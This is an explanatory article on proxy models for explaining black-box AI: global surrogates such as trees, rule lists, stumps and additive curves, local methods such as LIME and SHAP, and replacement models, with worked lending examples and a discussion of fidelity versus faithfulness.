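# Visual proxy models for explaining black-box AI: how they work, how faithful they are and where they stop scaling

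## Black boxes, proxy models and what faithful means

A proxy model is a simpler or more readable model that people study in place of a complex one, called the target model. The target can be a credit-scoring system with a few dozen inputs or a language model with billions of internal numbers. Either way, nobody can tell from looking at it why it produces its outputs. The builder of a proxy hopes that it imitates the target closely enough for an explanation of the proxy to hold for the target too. Most proxies are presented as pictures, such as a decision tree, a bar chart of weights or a diagram of boxes and arrows.

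Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe an explanation as an interface that is "both an accurate proxy of the decision maker and comprehensible to humans". The tension between these two demands causes many of the difficulties with proxy models.

### Why people call a readable file a black box

A trained neural network is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can print every number, run the network on an input and record each intermediate result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that this makes a network far easier to observe and tamper with than a brain.

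*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box: functions that are proprietary and functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend. Publishing a network's parameters ends the secrecy but doesn't make the network less complicated. Its developers choose the training data and the procedure that adjusts the parameters, but not what the parameters come to encode. There is therefore no design document that explains them, and a single parameter means nothing on its own.

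Good test results do not remove the worry, because a model can be right for a bad reason. MIT News' *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want* describes a model that correctly labels a skin lesion as cancerous, but does so because of an unrelated mark that often appears in photographs of cancerous tissue. The model scores well as long as the test photographs also contain the mark, but it misses cancers in a clinic where the mark is absent.

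### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a sequence of layers. The input is a list of numbers, called a vector. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by stored numbers called weights (or parameters), applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative value with zero, and passes the result on. The nonlinear functions make the network harder to interpret because the effect of one input comes to depend on the values of the others. Without them, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single multiplication, and a person could read off how much each input counts.

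The values that the layers produce on a particular input are activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, and text comes out one token at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that keeps one vector for each token and updates those vectors layer by layer. A transformer layer has two parts:

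- Attention moves information between tokens. For each token it computes how much to draw from the other tokens it has access to, and adds a weighted mix of what they hold.
- The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately, with no access to the other tokens. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies the nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original length.

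Both parts add to the vector instead of overwriting it. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h (next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final vector, after all the layers, equals the initial vector plus the outputs of every attention part and every MLP. Barez and colleagues treat this sum as central to the study of transformers because it lets researchers divide the final vector into contributions from particular parts.

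An obvious plan would be to label each position in a layer, each neuron, with the concept it responds to. It mostly fails, because single neurons often respond to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers therefore look for features: learned internal units that are active on few inputs and that often match a recognisable concept. (Papers on simpler models often use the same word for a column of the data, such as age or income. That is an input variable.)

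### Fitting from outside, swapping from inside

One way to build a proxy without knowing the target's internals is to run the target on many inputs, record the outputs and train a simple model, called a surrogate, on the pairs. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023) note in *DeforestVis* that this method works for any type of target because it requires only the inputs and the predictions. It even works on a proprietary model, provided that the owner answers queries. Craven and Shavlik note in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* that the builder can also query the target on made-up inputs, and so collect examples exactly where the surrogate needs them. Because the surrogate is trained on the target's outputs rather than the true answers, a good surrogate also reproduces the target's errors.

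The other way is to copy the target and replace some of its internal parts with readable imitations, which gives a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, replaces the MLPs of a language model with transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to imitate the layers they replace. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others, and to the answer, on one prompt. Building a replacement model requires the target's weights. The imitations have to match values in the middle of the computation as well as the final answer, so there is more reason to expect a replacement model to reach its answers the way the target does. How closely it does so has to be tested.

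Proxies also differ in how many inputs they cover. A global proxy imitates the target's behaviour on all inputs, while a local proxy imitates it only on a single input and similar ones, such as one loan applicant and others much like her.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the proxy's outputs match the target's. For classifiers, Craven and Shavlik define it as the percentage of test examples that the proxy and target assign to the same class. Accuracy instead compares outputs with the truth, so a proxy with 100% fidelity to a target that is right 80% of the time is also right 80% of the time.

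A proxy is faithful if it reaches its outputs in the same way as the target, so that what a reader learns from the proxy is true of the target. A proxy can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when the applicant's income exceeds a threshold and ignores everything else. An analyst fits a surrogate to its decisions, and the surrogate instead approves applicants who have a savings account. In the bank's records, everyone above the threshold has such an account and nobody below it does, so the surrogate matches every decision while using a different feature.

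| Applicant | In the records? | Target (uses income) | Surrogate (uses account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, account | yes | approve | approve |
| Low income, no account | yes | refuse | refuse |
| High income, no account | no | approve | refuse |
| Low income, account | no | refuse | approve |

The surrogate has 100% fidelity on the records, but its explanation, "refused for lack of a savings account", is false. An applicant who opens an account because of it will be refused again. An intervention that changes the account while holding income fixed would expose the error, because the target's decision would stay the same.

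More test inputs would have caught that error, but they do not always help. Suppose one program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another computes n(n+1)/2. Their outputs agree for every n, so fidelity is perfect on every possible input, but a description of the second program is still a wrong description of the first. Telling them apart requires inspecting the intermediate values (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on in the first program). A surrogate usually has no inner steps that correspond to the target's, so we can reasonably ask only that it depends on the same inputs in the same way. A replacement model must also get the steps right.

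Rudin's real-world counterpart to the bank is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. A linear proxy could therefore depend on race even if COMPAS makes no use of race beyond those correlations, so ProPublica's model could not settle whether the accusation was true.

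*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines when an open language model can stand in for a closed one. It compares eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each pair of models, it measures how well one model's confidence in "yes" predicts the other's, and how well the shifts in their confidence agree when one sentence at a time is deleted from the prompt. The median squared correlation, where 1 is perfect linear agreement, was 0.72 for the answers and 0.45 for the effects of deletion, and the second figure was lower for every pair. None of these models had been fitted to another, so the result does not apply directly to surrogates, but it is good evidence that agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons.

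The models agree on answers partly because both answer correctly. On the questions that both got right, the gap reversed. Among the open models, attention patterns were nearly the same (a median of 0.90), yet they predicted almost nothing about which deletions would change the answer.

Matching outputs do not establish matching mechanisms, though it is easy to assume they do. Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism can be absent from the proxy and present in the target even when both give the same output. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the same most probable next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper concludes that the quality of the replacement cannot explain why a certain mechanism was not found in it. The 98.7% figure does not support that conclusion, because it measures only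 agreement between outputs.

Rudin argues that an explanation "must be wrong" somewhere, since one that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept that every such approximation loses information but draw a milder conclusion, that researchers should establish how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs rather than whether it is faithful at all. This standard seems more useful, because a tool can be worth having for sorting film reviews and still be useless for legal questions. It requires a way to measure faithfulness, though, and the target model's true reasoning is unknown. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough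 to judge an explanation would not need one. Interventions offer a way to measure faithfulness, because anyone with access to the target can make a deliberate change and check how it responds.

The literature uses "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently, so readers of the original papers should check what each one measured. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) calls a score for matching outputs "faithfulness". The "proxy fidelity problem" in the survey by Barez and colleagues concerns mechanisms, so it is about faithfulness.

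### Why the picture is part of the method

A proxy is useful as an explanation only if people can read it, which depends on its complexity, the amount a reader must take in. Complexity is measured in leaves for a tree, rules for a rule list, weights for a linear model, and nodes and edges for a graph. A tree of yes-or-no questions that is four questions deep has at most 16 leaves and fits on a page. At ten questions deep it can have 1,024 leaves, and at twenty more than a million. A reader could still follow one path through the largest of these trees, but could not take in the whole tree. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

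Counting leaves is a crude measure of what a reader can follow. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged this but counted nodes and symbols because comprehensibility itself was hard to measure. More than two decades later, Guidotti and colleagues found no work in their survey that had tested how long people need to understand an explanation. They also stress that the right size for an explanation depends on the reader. Someone who has to act in an emergency needs a simple explanation, whereas a loan officer with more time may prefer a fuller one.

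For these reasons, researchers often build the display along with the proxy. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues made a tool in which users add small rules one by one and watch fidelity change as the display grows. *Circuit Tracing* also introduces visualisation tools for its graphs. But a clear display can mislead, because it is persuasive even when it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest this may be the worst case.

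*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between readability, fidelity and coverage in surrogate models. A small model cannot match a complicated target everywhere. A larger model matches it better but is harder to read. A small model can match the target well over a smaller region, but the reader then learns only about that region, and if it is tiny, the explanation may be almost useless even though it is accurate and simple.

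### From wing design to language models

Proxy models came to AI from engineering. A simulation of the airflow around a wing can take hours or days, so engineers fit a faster approximation to a limited number of runs and search that instead. They call it a metamodel, an emulator or a surrogate. Readability, rather than speed, became the aim when researchers began to extract rules from neural networks in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Several early methods assumed that each internal unit behaves like an on-off switch, and Craven and Shavlik report that methods of this type typically produced rule sets far too complex to follow. Their own algorithm from the mid-1990s, TREPAN, dropped the assumption, queried the network as a black box and built a decision tree from its outputs. Local surrogates became popular after 2016 with LIME. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable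 LLM Feature Circuits*, turned to transcoders because MLPs made fine-grained analysis of language models difficult. A year later, *Circuit Tracing* used a variant of transcoders to build a replacement model for an 18-layer language model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released the method for public use, with an interactive viewer, and said that the method's graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took. By 2026 researchers were applying replacement models to language models of up to 14 billion parameters.

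## Trees, rules and curves fitted to a whole model

A global surrogate may be a tree, a list of rules or a set of curves. In each case, the builder runs the target model on a set of inputs and fits the simpler model to the outputs. The inputs can be the target's training records, newer records of the same kind, or invented ones. The builder then prunes parts that add little fidelity and measures the surrogate's fidelity on inputs not used in the fitting.

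The example code for *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, still uses this method. It fits a tree of at most three levels to a neural network's predicted labels instead of the original labels.

### A lending model and its tree

Suppose a lender's small neural network approves or refuses applicants based on their income, debt payments as a share of income, and years of credit history. An analyst runs it on 1,000 past applicants. It approves 480 and refuses 520, so a surrogate that refused everyone would already have a fidelity of 52%.

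A standard tree algorithm tries every variable and every threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups purest. A common measure is Gini impurity, which is 1 − p² − (1 − p)² for a group in which the target approves a share p. It is 0 when everyone in the group got the same answer and 0.5 when the answers divide evenly. For all 1,000 applicants it is 1 − 0.48² − 0.52², or about 0.499. Splitting at an income of $40,000 gives a group of 450 with 80 approvals (impurity 0.292) and a group of 550 with 400 approvals (0.397). The average, weighted by group size, is 0.350, a gain of about 0.149. If no other split gains more, the algorithm keeps this one and repeats the search within each group. Here it finds a debt threshold for each:

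| Leaf | Applicants | Target approves | Target refuses | Tree's answer | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $40,000, debt under 10% | 100 | 70 | 30 | approve | 70 |
| Income under $40,000, debt 10% or more | 350 | 10 | 340 | refuse | 340 |
| Income $40,000 or more, debt under 35% | 400 | 360 | 40 | approve | 360 |
| Income $40,000 or more, debt 35% or more | 150 | 40 | 110 | refuse | 110 |

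The tree agrees with the network on 880 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 88%. The income split alone would have matched 770.

A third level splits each leaf again, mostly on credit history. Suppose the matches in the four rows rise to 90, 344, 375 and 131, for a total of 940 (94%). The tree now has eight leaves instead of four and seven questions instead of three. The extra split in the second row gained only four matches, so the analyst prunes it and keeps a seven-leaf tree with 936 matches. On 500 new applicants, the four-leaf tree might match 436 answers (87.2%) and the seven-leaf tree 457 (91.4%). The larger tree's match rate drops more on new applicants because some of its splits fit chance patterns in the original 1,000 records.

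*Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) reports the same trade-off for a neural network trained on real credit data from FICO, the credit-scoring company. A tree six levels deep had a fidelity of 94.2% with 101 nodes. At eight levels it reached 97.7% with 203 nodes, and at fourteen levels 100% with 325. The paper doesn't mention a held-out set. This matters most for the 100% figure, because a tree with no depth limit will eventually match every recorded output of any model that always gives the same output for the same input. A perfect score on those records is therefore weak evidence that the tree would match the network on new applicants.

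### Trees that query the target as they grow

Each split leaves fewer records for the next. The smallest leaf in the lending tree has 100 applicants, and after a few more levels an ordinary algorithm would be choosing thresholds from a dozen cases. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm avoids this shortage by querying the network at every split. It generates inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path from the root to the current node and runs the network on them until it has at least 1,000 examples, including the real ones.

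TREPAN also decides where to grow next. For each leaf it computes

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that end up in the leaf and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network there. The product is the share of all inputs on which that leaf is wrong about the network. In the lending tree it is 0.03 for the first row, 0.01 for the second and 0.04 for each of the others. With room for only three more splits, TREPAN would leave the second leaf whole, which is the one the analyst pruned back. It stops splitting a leaf once it has high confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same answer, and it stops altogether at a size limit that the user sets.

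TREPAN's splits can combine several conditions. Starting from the best single condition, the algorithm searches for an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if at least m of n listed conditions hold. For example, one node can test whether an input meets at least two of three conditions: income over $40,000, debt under 35%, and more than three years of credit history. An ordinary tree needs five nodes for the same test and has to repeat two of the conditions.

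Craven and Shavlik tested the method on networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units and limited each tree to 15 internal nodes. On held-out examples, the trees agreed with the networks 95.9% of the time for congressional voting records, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for protein-coding regions in DNA and 85.7% for promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The trees averaged between 9 and 12 internal nodes. For the protein task, a conventional algorithm trained on the true labels produced a tree with 155 internal nodes. The TREPAN tree had fewer nodes partly because each node can test several conditions, but it also had far fewer conditions in total, 36 compared with 155.

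The trees fitted to the networks' answers were also more accurate than the conventional trees fitted to the true labels, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. For heart disease, they scored 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for the conventional trees and 84.5% for the network itself. The data covered only 303 patients, so having many examples labelled by a fairly good network probably helped more than having a few labelled correctly.

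When TREPAN invents inputs, it draws each variable from that variable's own distribution, independently of the others except for the conditions on the path. It can therefore produce a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the tree may use splits on such impossible cases. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which are bell-shaped clouds of points, to the real records. Variables are independent within each cloud, but the clouds have different centres, so the mixture keeps some of the correlations in the data.

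To sample inputs for a leaf, the algorithm works out how much of each cloud lies inside the leaf's limits, picks a cloud with a probability proportional to that amount, and draws each variable from the part of the bell curve within the limits. Every draw is usable. An older method, known as born-again trees, draws from the whole distribution and discards whatever misses the leaf, which leaves it with few new examples deep in the tree. Bastani and colleagues then choose the variable i and threshold t with the largest gain:

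G(i, t) = H(leaf) − H(leaf, xᵢ ≤ t) − H(leaf, xᵢ > t)

H is the Gini impurity of the target's answers in a region, multiplied by the probability that an input falls there. The calculation is the same as in the lending example, but it uses sampled inputs instead of a fixed set of records.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree approaches the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited samples. This guarantees stability, but not that the final tree matches the target well. In practice the stability was only partial. When the researchers extracted ten trees from one diabetes model with 20,000 samples per estimate, an average of 67% of corresponding nodes were identical between two trees, compared with 25% for born-again trees. Anyone interpreting a particular node should know that a second run might well have produced a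 different one.

The method had higher fidelity than CART, a standard tree algorithm, in all twelve comparisons on additional data sets, though sometimes only narrowly. Fidelity was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. For a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many trees) trained on breast cancer data, the method scored 0.957 and CART scored 0.945. For one trained on prostate cancer data, the scores were 0.900 and 0.818.

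The diabetes model was a random forest with 384 input variables. It predicted rather poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true labels. A 31-node tree extracted from it had a strange branch that classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor might have begun preventive treatment. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was present in both the forest and the data. A ranking of variables by overall importance would have missed it, because it holds only in that subgroup. For example, abdominal pain had a correlation of +0.008 with high risk among all patients and −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol.

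Trees represent such interactions easily, since each question applies only to the cases that reach it, but they handle slanted boundaries badly. If a lender's model approves whenever income exceeds five times the loan, the boundary on a chart of income against loan size is a slanted line. A tree that compares one variable at a time with a threshold can only approximate that line with a staircase, and every step needs another leaf.

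Both TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues are greedy, meaning they take the best split available at each step and never revisit it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that exact solvers for optimal trees and rule lists would work just as well with the target's outputs as labels, and would give the best available trade-off between fidelity and size. Some targets can be copied perfectly. The survey cites Vidal and Schiffer (2020), who showed how to convert any random forest into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every input. That tree may still be too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a given forest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

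### Lists and sets of rules

Every path through a tree starts with the same test, even if that test is irrelevant to the cases the path leads to. Rules do not have to share conditions. The simplest way to arrange them is a rule list, a chain of "if … then … else if …" statements in which the first rule that fits an input determines the output.

*RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) fits such lists to classifiers. It generates all the inputs in advance rather than at each split. It counts how often each combination of categorical values occurs in the training data and draws combinations at those rates. It then fills in the numerical variables with values close to those of real records that have the same combination, which makes absurd applicants less likely. The target labels the sample, and an algorithm called Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists fits the list to those labels. This algorithm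 needs numerical variables cut into ranges and a set of condition combinations that occur often. It favours short lists and simple rules, and the user can strengthen or relax this preference.

Mean fidelity was above 90% on most of the seven public data sets, and between about 87% and 92% on the two hardest. Deeper networks were sometimes harder to imitate. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, rule lists matched networks with one, two and four hidden layers 96.4%, 92.1% and 89.1% of the time, but on breast cancer data depth made almost no difference. Using more invented inputs generally raised fidelity but made the lists much longer. Ming and colleagues therefore suggest starting with as many invented inputs as training records and adding more until the fidelity is good enough or the list passes a tolerable length, such as 60 rules.

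A drawback of a list is that each rule after the first depends on the ones before it. The seventh rule applies only to inputs that matched none of the first six, so to know which inputs it covers, a reader has to combine its conditions with the negation of all six. Dividing variables into ranges beforehand also limits which thresholds the list can express.

Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, drop the fixed order. Their system, SuRE, sorts each numerical variable into a few levels, by default low, medium and high, and fits a random forest of 100 trees to the target's answers. Nobody could read the forest, but each node in it corresponds to a rule, made up of the conditions on the path to that node. SuRE extracts a small set of these rules in three steps:

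- It goes down each tree and keeps the first node on each branch whose rule is short enough, covers enough cases and agrees with the target often enough. The user sets all three limits. Everything below that node is discarded, which favours short, general rules over slightly more exact ones.
- From the resulting pool it picks the rule that covers the most cases, then the rule that covers the most cases still uncovered, and so on, until the next rule would add less than 0.5%.
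- It joins rules that begin with the same conditions into one branching structure, so that "income low and debt high" and "income low and history short" share a first node.

The researchers tried this on ten data sets, including one with 6,317 loan records. When every rule had to reach at least 85% fidelity, at most about 15 rules were enough to cover the cases in nine of the ten. For targets with two classes, rules with two conditions were usually enough. A single surrogate tree under the same limits needed fewer rules, but they were longer, and the tree covered less of the data when its rules were kept short.

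Coverage is also the weak point. When Yuan and colleagues raised the minimum fidelity towards 90%, coverage fell sharply on all ten data sets, because many cases had no rule that was both short and accurate enough, and so had no explanation. Their method turns part of the usual loss of fidelity into a loss of coverage, which the user can at least see. An unordered set can also contain two rules that cover the same applicant and give opposite answers.

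### Votes from one-question trees

The smallest possible tree has one question and two leaves, and its name is a decision stump. A single stump is rarely a good surrogate, but a weighted vote of several can be. DeforestVis, the tool by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues in which users add small rules and watch fidelity change, builds the vote with AdaBoost, an algorithm from the 1990s. In its standard form, with N inputs and the target's answers coded as +1 and −1, it works as follows:

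1. Give every input the weight wᵢ = 1/N.
2. Fit a stump Gₘ to the weighted inputs, and let errₘ be the total weight of those on which it disagrees with the target.
3. Give the stump the voting power αₘ = log((1 − errₘ)/errₘ).
4. Multiply the weight of each input the stump got wrong by e^αₘ, rescale all weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

The surrogate's answer is the sign of the sum of all votes, α₁G₁(x) + α₂G₂(x) + … A stump that is right half the time has zero voting power.

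In the lending example, the first stump would be the income split, which disagrees with the network on 230 of the 1,000 applicants. Its error is 0.23, and its voting power is log(0.77/0.23), about 1.21. Each of the 230 then counts 3.35 times as much. After rescaling, they carry exactly half the total weight, so the next stump has to match the network on many of them to be useful.

For a breast cancer data set with nine input variables, three stumps gave a fidelity above 97% and eleven gave 100%. For a diabetes data set with eight variables, eight stumps gave just over 90%, and the best surrogate, which used many more, reached about 96%. One reason to discount these figures is that they measure agreement on the training data. Another is that the target, an Explainable Boosting Machine, was unusually easy to match. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues chose it because it leads to fewer rules than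 the alternatives they tried. This type of model is mostly a sum of separate effects, one for each variable, and a vote of stumps has the same form. Matching a target with a different structure could take many more stumps, or be impossible with any number of them.

### One curve per variable

Adding up all the stumps that concern income gives a step-shaped curve, with income along the bottom and the total vote on the vertical axis. An additive surrogate fits such curves directly, one for each of its p input variables:

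F̂(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Here h₀ is a constant and each hᵢ is a curve that shows how much variable i adds to or subtracts from the output at each value of that variable. To explain the output for one applicant, a reader finds the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds the heights. *Scalable black-box model explainability through low-dimensional visualizations* (Sinha, 2017) proposed a model of this kind so that users could see the contributions of all the variables at once.

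In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) chose curves to minimise the average squared difference between the sum of the curves and the target's output. For a classifier, that output is the raw score behind the decision rather than just "approve" or "refuse", so the method needs access to the target's scores. They built one version of the curves from small trees and another from splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly, and got nearly the same results from both.

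The curves can expose behaviour that nobody intended. Lenders expect certain variables to push a credit score in one direction only. For a network trained on FICO's credit data, the curves for 15 of 16 such variables went in the expected direction, but the curve for the number of months since an applicant last opened an account rose where it should have fallen. The researchers then changed that variable in the data and ran the network again. Its output rose for 70% of the samples, so the curve matched the network's typical behaviour. They also added 1.0 to the recorded number of bicycle rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, and retrained a network on the altered data. When they fitted new curves, the humidity curve had a bump in that range.

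The overall fit was less impressive. On loan data from an online lender, the surrogate's predictions typically differed from the network's by about 1.7 points (the root of the average squared difference). This was less than half the gap for the best other method tested, but almost as large as the network's own error of 1.9 points against the true values.

Additive models cannot express interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another, but some rules that seem to involve an interaction can be written as a sum. The lending tree, for example, has a debt limit of 10% for low incomes and 35% for high ones. An additive score can reproduce it by giving 2 points for an income of $40,000 or more, then adding 1 point for debt under 10%, subtracting 1 for debt between 10% and 35%, and subtracting 3 for anything higher. Approving every positive total gives the same answers as the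 four-leaf tree. Additive models fail when the effect of a variable changes direction. Eight in the morning is a busy hour for bicycle rentals on a working day but a quiet one at the weekend, so no single curve for the time of day can fit both.

In such a case, the fitted curve shows an average, which may be flat. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial formula that included the product x₁ × x₂, where both variables ranged evenly from −1 to 1. When x₁ is positive, raising x₂ increases the product, and when x₁ is negative, raising x₂ lowers it by as much. These effects cancel, so the curve for x₂ came out the same as for a formula without the product. A reader could not tell from that curve that x₂ also acted through the product. The only sign was the overall error, which was 0.07 to 0.08 for the formula without interactions and 0.35 for the one with them.

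Adding terms for pairs of variables partly fixes this. On the bicycle data, these terms cut the surrogate's error in predicting actual rentals from 0.98 to 0.60, while the network's error was 0.38. But each pair must be drawn as a surface instead of a curve, and the data set's 12 variables form 66 pairs. Time of day and type of day also interacted with temperature, and a term for all three has too many dimensions for an ordinary chart.

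## Simple models fitted around one prediction

The additive surrogate for bicycle rentals had problems because the effect of the hour depends on the type of day and the temperature. These interactions matter much less when explaining only why the network predicted few rentals for eight o'clock on one cold Saturday. The surrogate then doesn't have to cover working days or July, and a straight line may follow the network closely enough over an hour or two and a few degrees.

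Poyiadzi and colleagues tested this idea by fitting sparse linear classifiers to a target model trained on diabetes data, using neighbourhoods of several sizes around one case. As the radius shrank, the surrogates tended to match the target more often while using fewer non-zero weights, because a curved boundary between two predicted classes looks straighter over a smaller area. But if the neighbourhood is so small that no boundary crosses it, the target predicts the same class everywhere in it, and a surrogate can have perfect fidelity while ignoring all the variables.

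### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the best-known local surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with examples that include a classifier of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. To explain why the classifier labels one post "atheism", LIME works as follows:

1. Represent the post as a string of ones, one for each distinct word in it.
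2. Make thousands of variants by deleting random sets of words, which turns some of the ones into zeros.
3. Run the target on every variant and record the probability it gives for "atheism".
4. Give each variant z a weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original post x and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Choose at most K words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and fit a weighted linear model to those words.

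For an image, the ones and zeros stand for patches of similar pixels, and a zero greys out the patch. In general, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the target, z′ is the string of ones and zeros for the variant z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the newsgroup example, the penalty is infinite for any surrogate that uses more than K words.

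The newsgroup classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on a separate collection of web pages about the same two subjects.

Ribeiro and colleagues also checked LIME against a known answer by using it to explain small decision trees and sparse linear classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This was a fairly easy test, because the targets and the surrogates both worked with the presence or absence of words. The researchers point out that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because no set of patches can express a tint. They also warn that there may be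 no faithful linear surrogate if the target is highly non-linear even close to the input.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which also gives each input variable a number. The numbers add up to the difference between the target's output for this input and its average output. SHAP divides that difference using a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley used in 1953 to share a payout among cooperating players.

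Suppose a lender's model gives approval scores that average 0.48, and it gives one applicant 0.90. Write v(S) for the model's average output when the variables in the set S keep this applicant's values and the others vary. With only income fixed, the average is 0.73. With only debt fixed, it is 0.58. The credit that income deserves depends on which variable comes first:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
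|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Debt, then income | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.285 | 0.135 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and 0.48 + 0.285 + 0.135 gives the applicant's score of 0.90. For M variables, the Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. Ten variables can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

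Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive explanation of this kind has three properties at once. The numbers must add up to the target's output, and an absent variable must get zero. If the target changes so that a variable contributes at least as much as before, whatever other variables are present, that variable's number must not fall.

They also show that the Shapley values are the weights of a linear surrogate. It is fitted in the same way as LIME's, but a variant that keeps s of the M variables gets the weight

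(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s variables from M. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the surrogate to match the average output and the applicant's output exactly. In the lending example, the two weights must therefore add up to 0.42. Income alone calls for 0.25 and debt alone for 0.10, which leaves 0.07 over. Least squares splits it evenly, giving 0.285 and 0.135 again.

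With four variables, SHAP gives a variant that keeps only one of them the same weight as a variant that keeps three. LIME would give far more weight to the variant that keeps three, since it is closer to the original. SHAP therefore explains a single prediction without concentrating on inputs close to the original.

### How the neighbourhood decides the explanation

Take a target with one input variable, f(x) = x³, and explain its output at x = 0. The curve is flat there, so the true slope is 0. Now fit a line by least squares to points spread evenly from −h to h. Its slope is the average of x · x³ divided by the average of x²:

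(h⁴/5) / (h²/3) = 3h²/5

The slope is 0.006 for h = 0.1, which would suggest that x hardly matters, and 2.4 for h = 2, which would suggest that x matters a great deal. Each line is the best possible fit to its own neighbourhood. The usual fidelity score doesn't help to choose between them, because the line accounts for 84% of the variation in the target's output at every value of h.

SHAP has no width to set in this example, but it needs a reference population. The Shapley value of x at 0 is f(0) minus the average output over that population. This value is 0 if the population is spread evenly from −2 to 2, and −2 if it is spread evenly from 0 to 2.

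Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a general result about this problem. If no surrogate of the chosen type can match the target everywhere, then every local surrogate, however good in its own neighbourhood, fits badly in some other neighbourhood. Which explanation is best therefore depends on which inputs it should cover.

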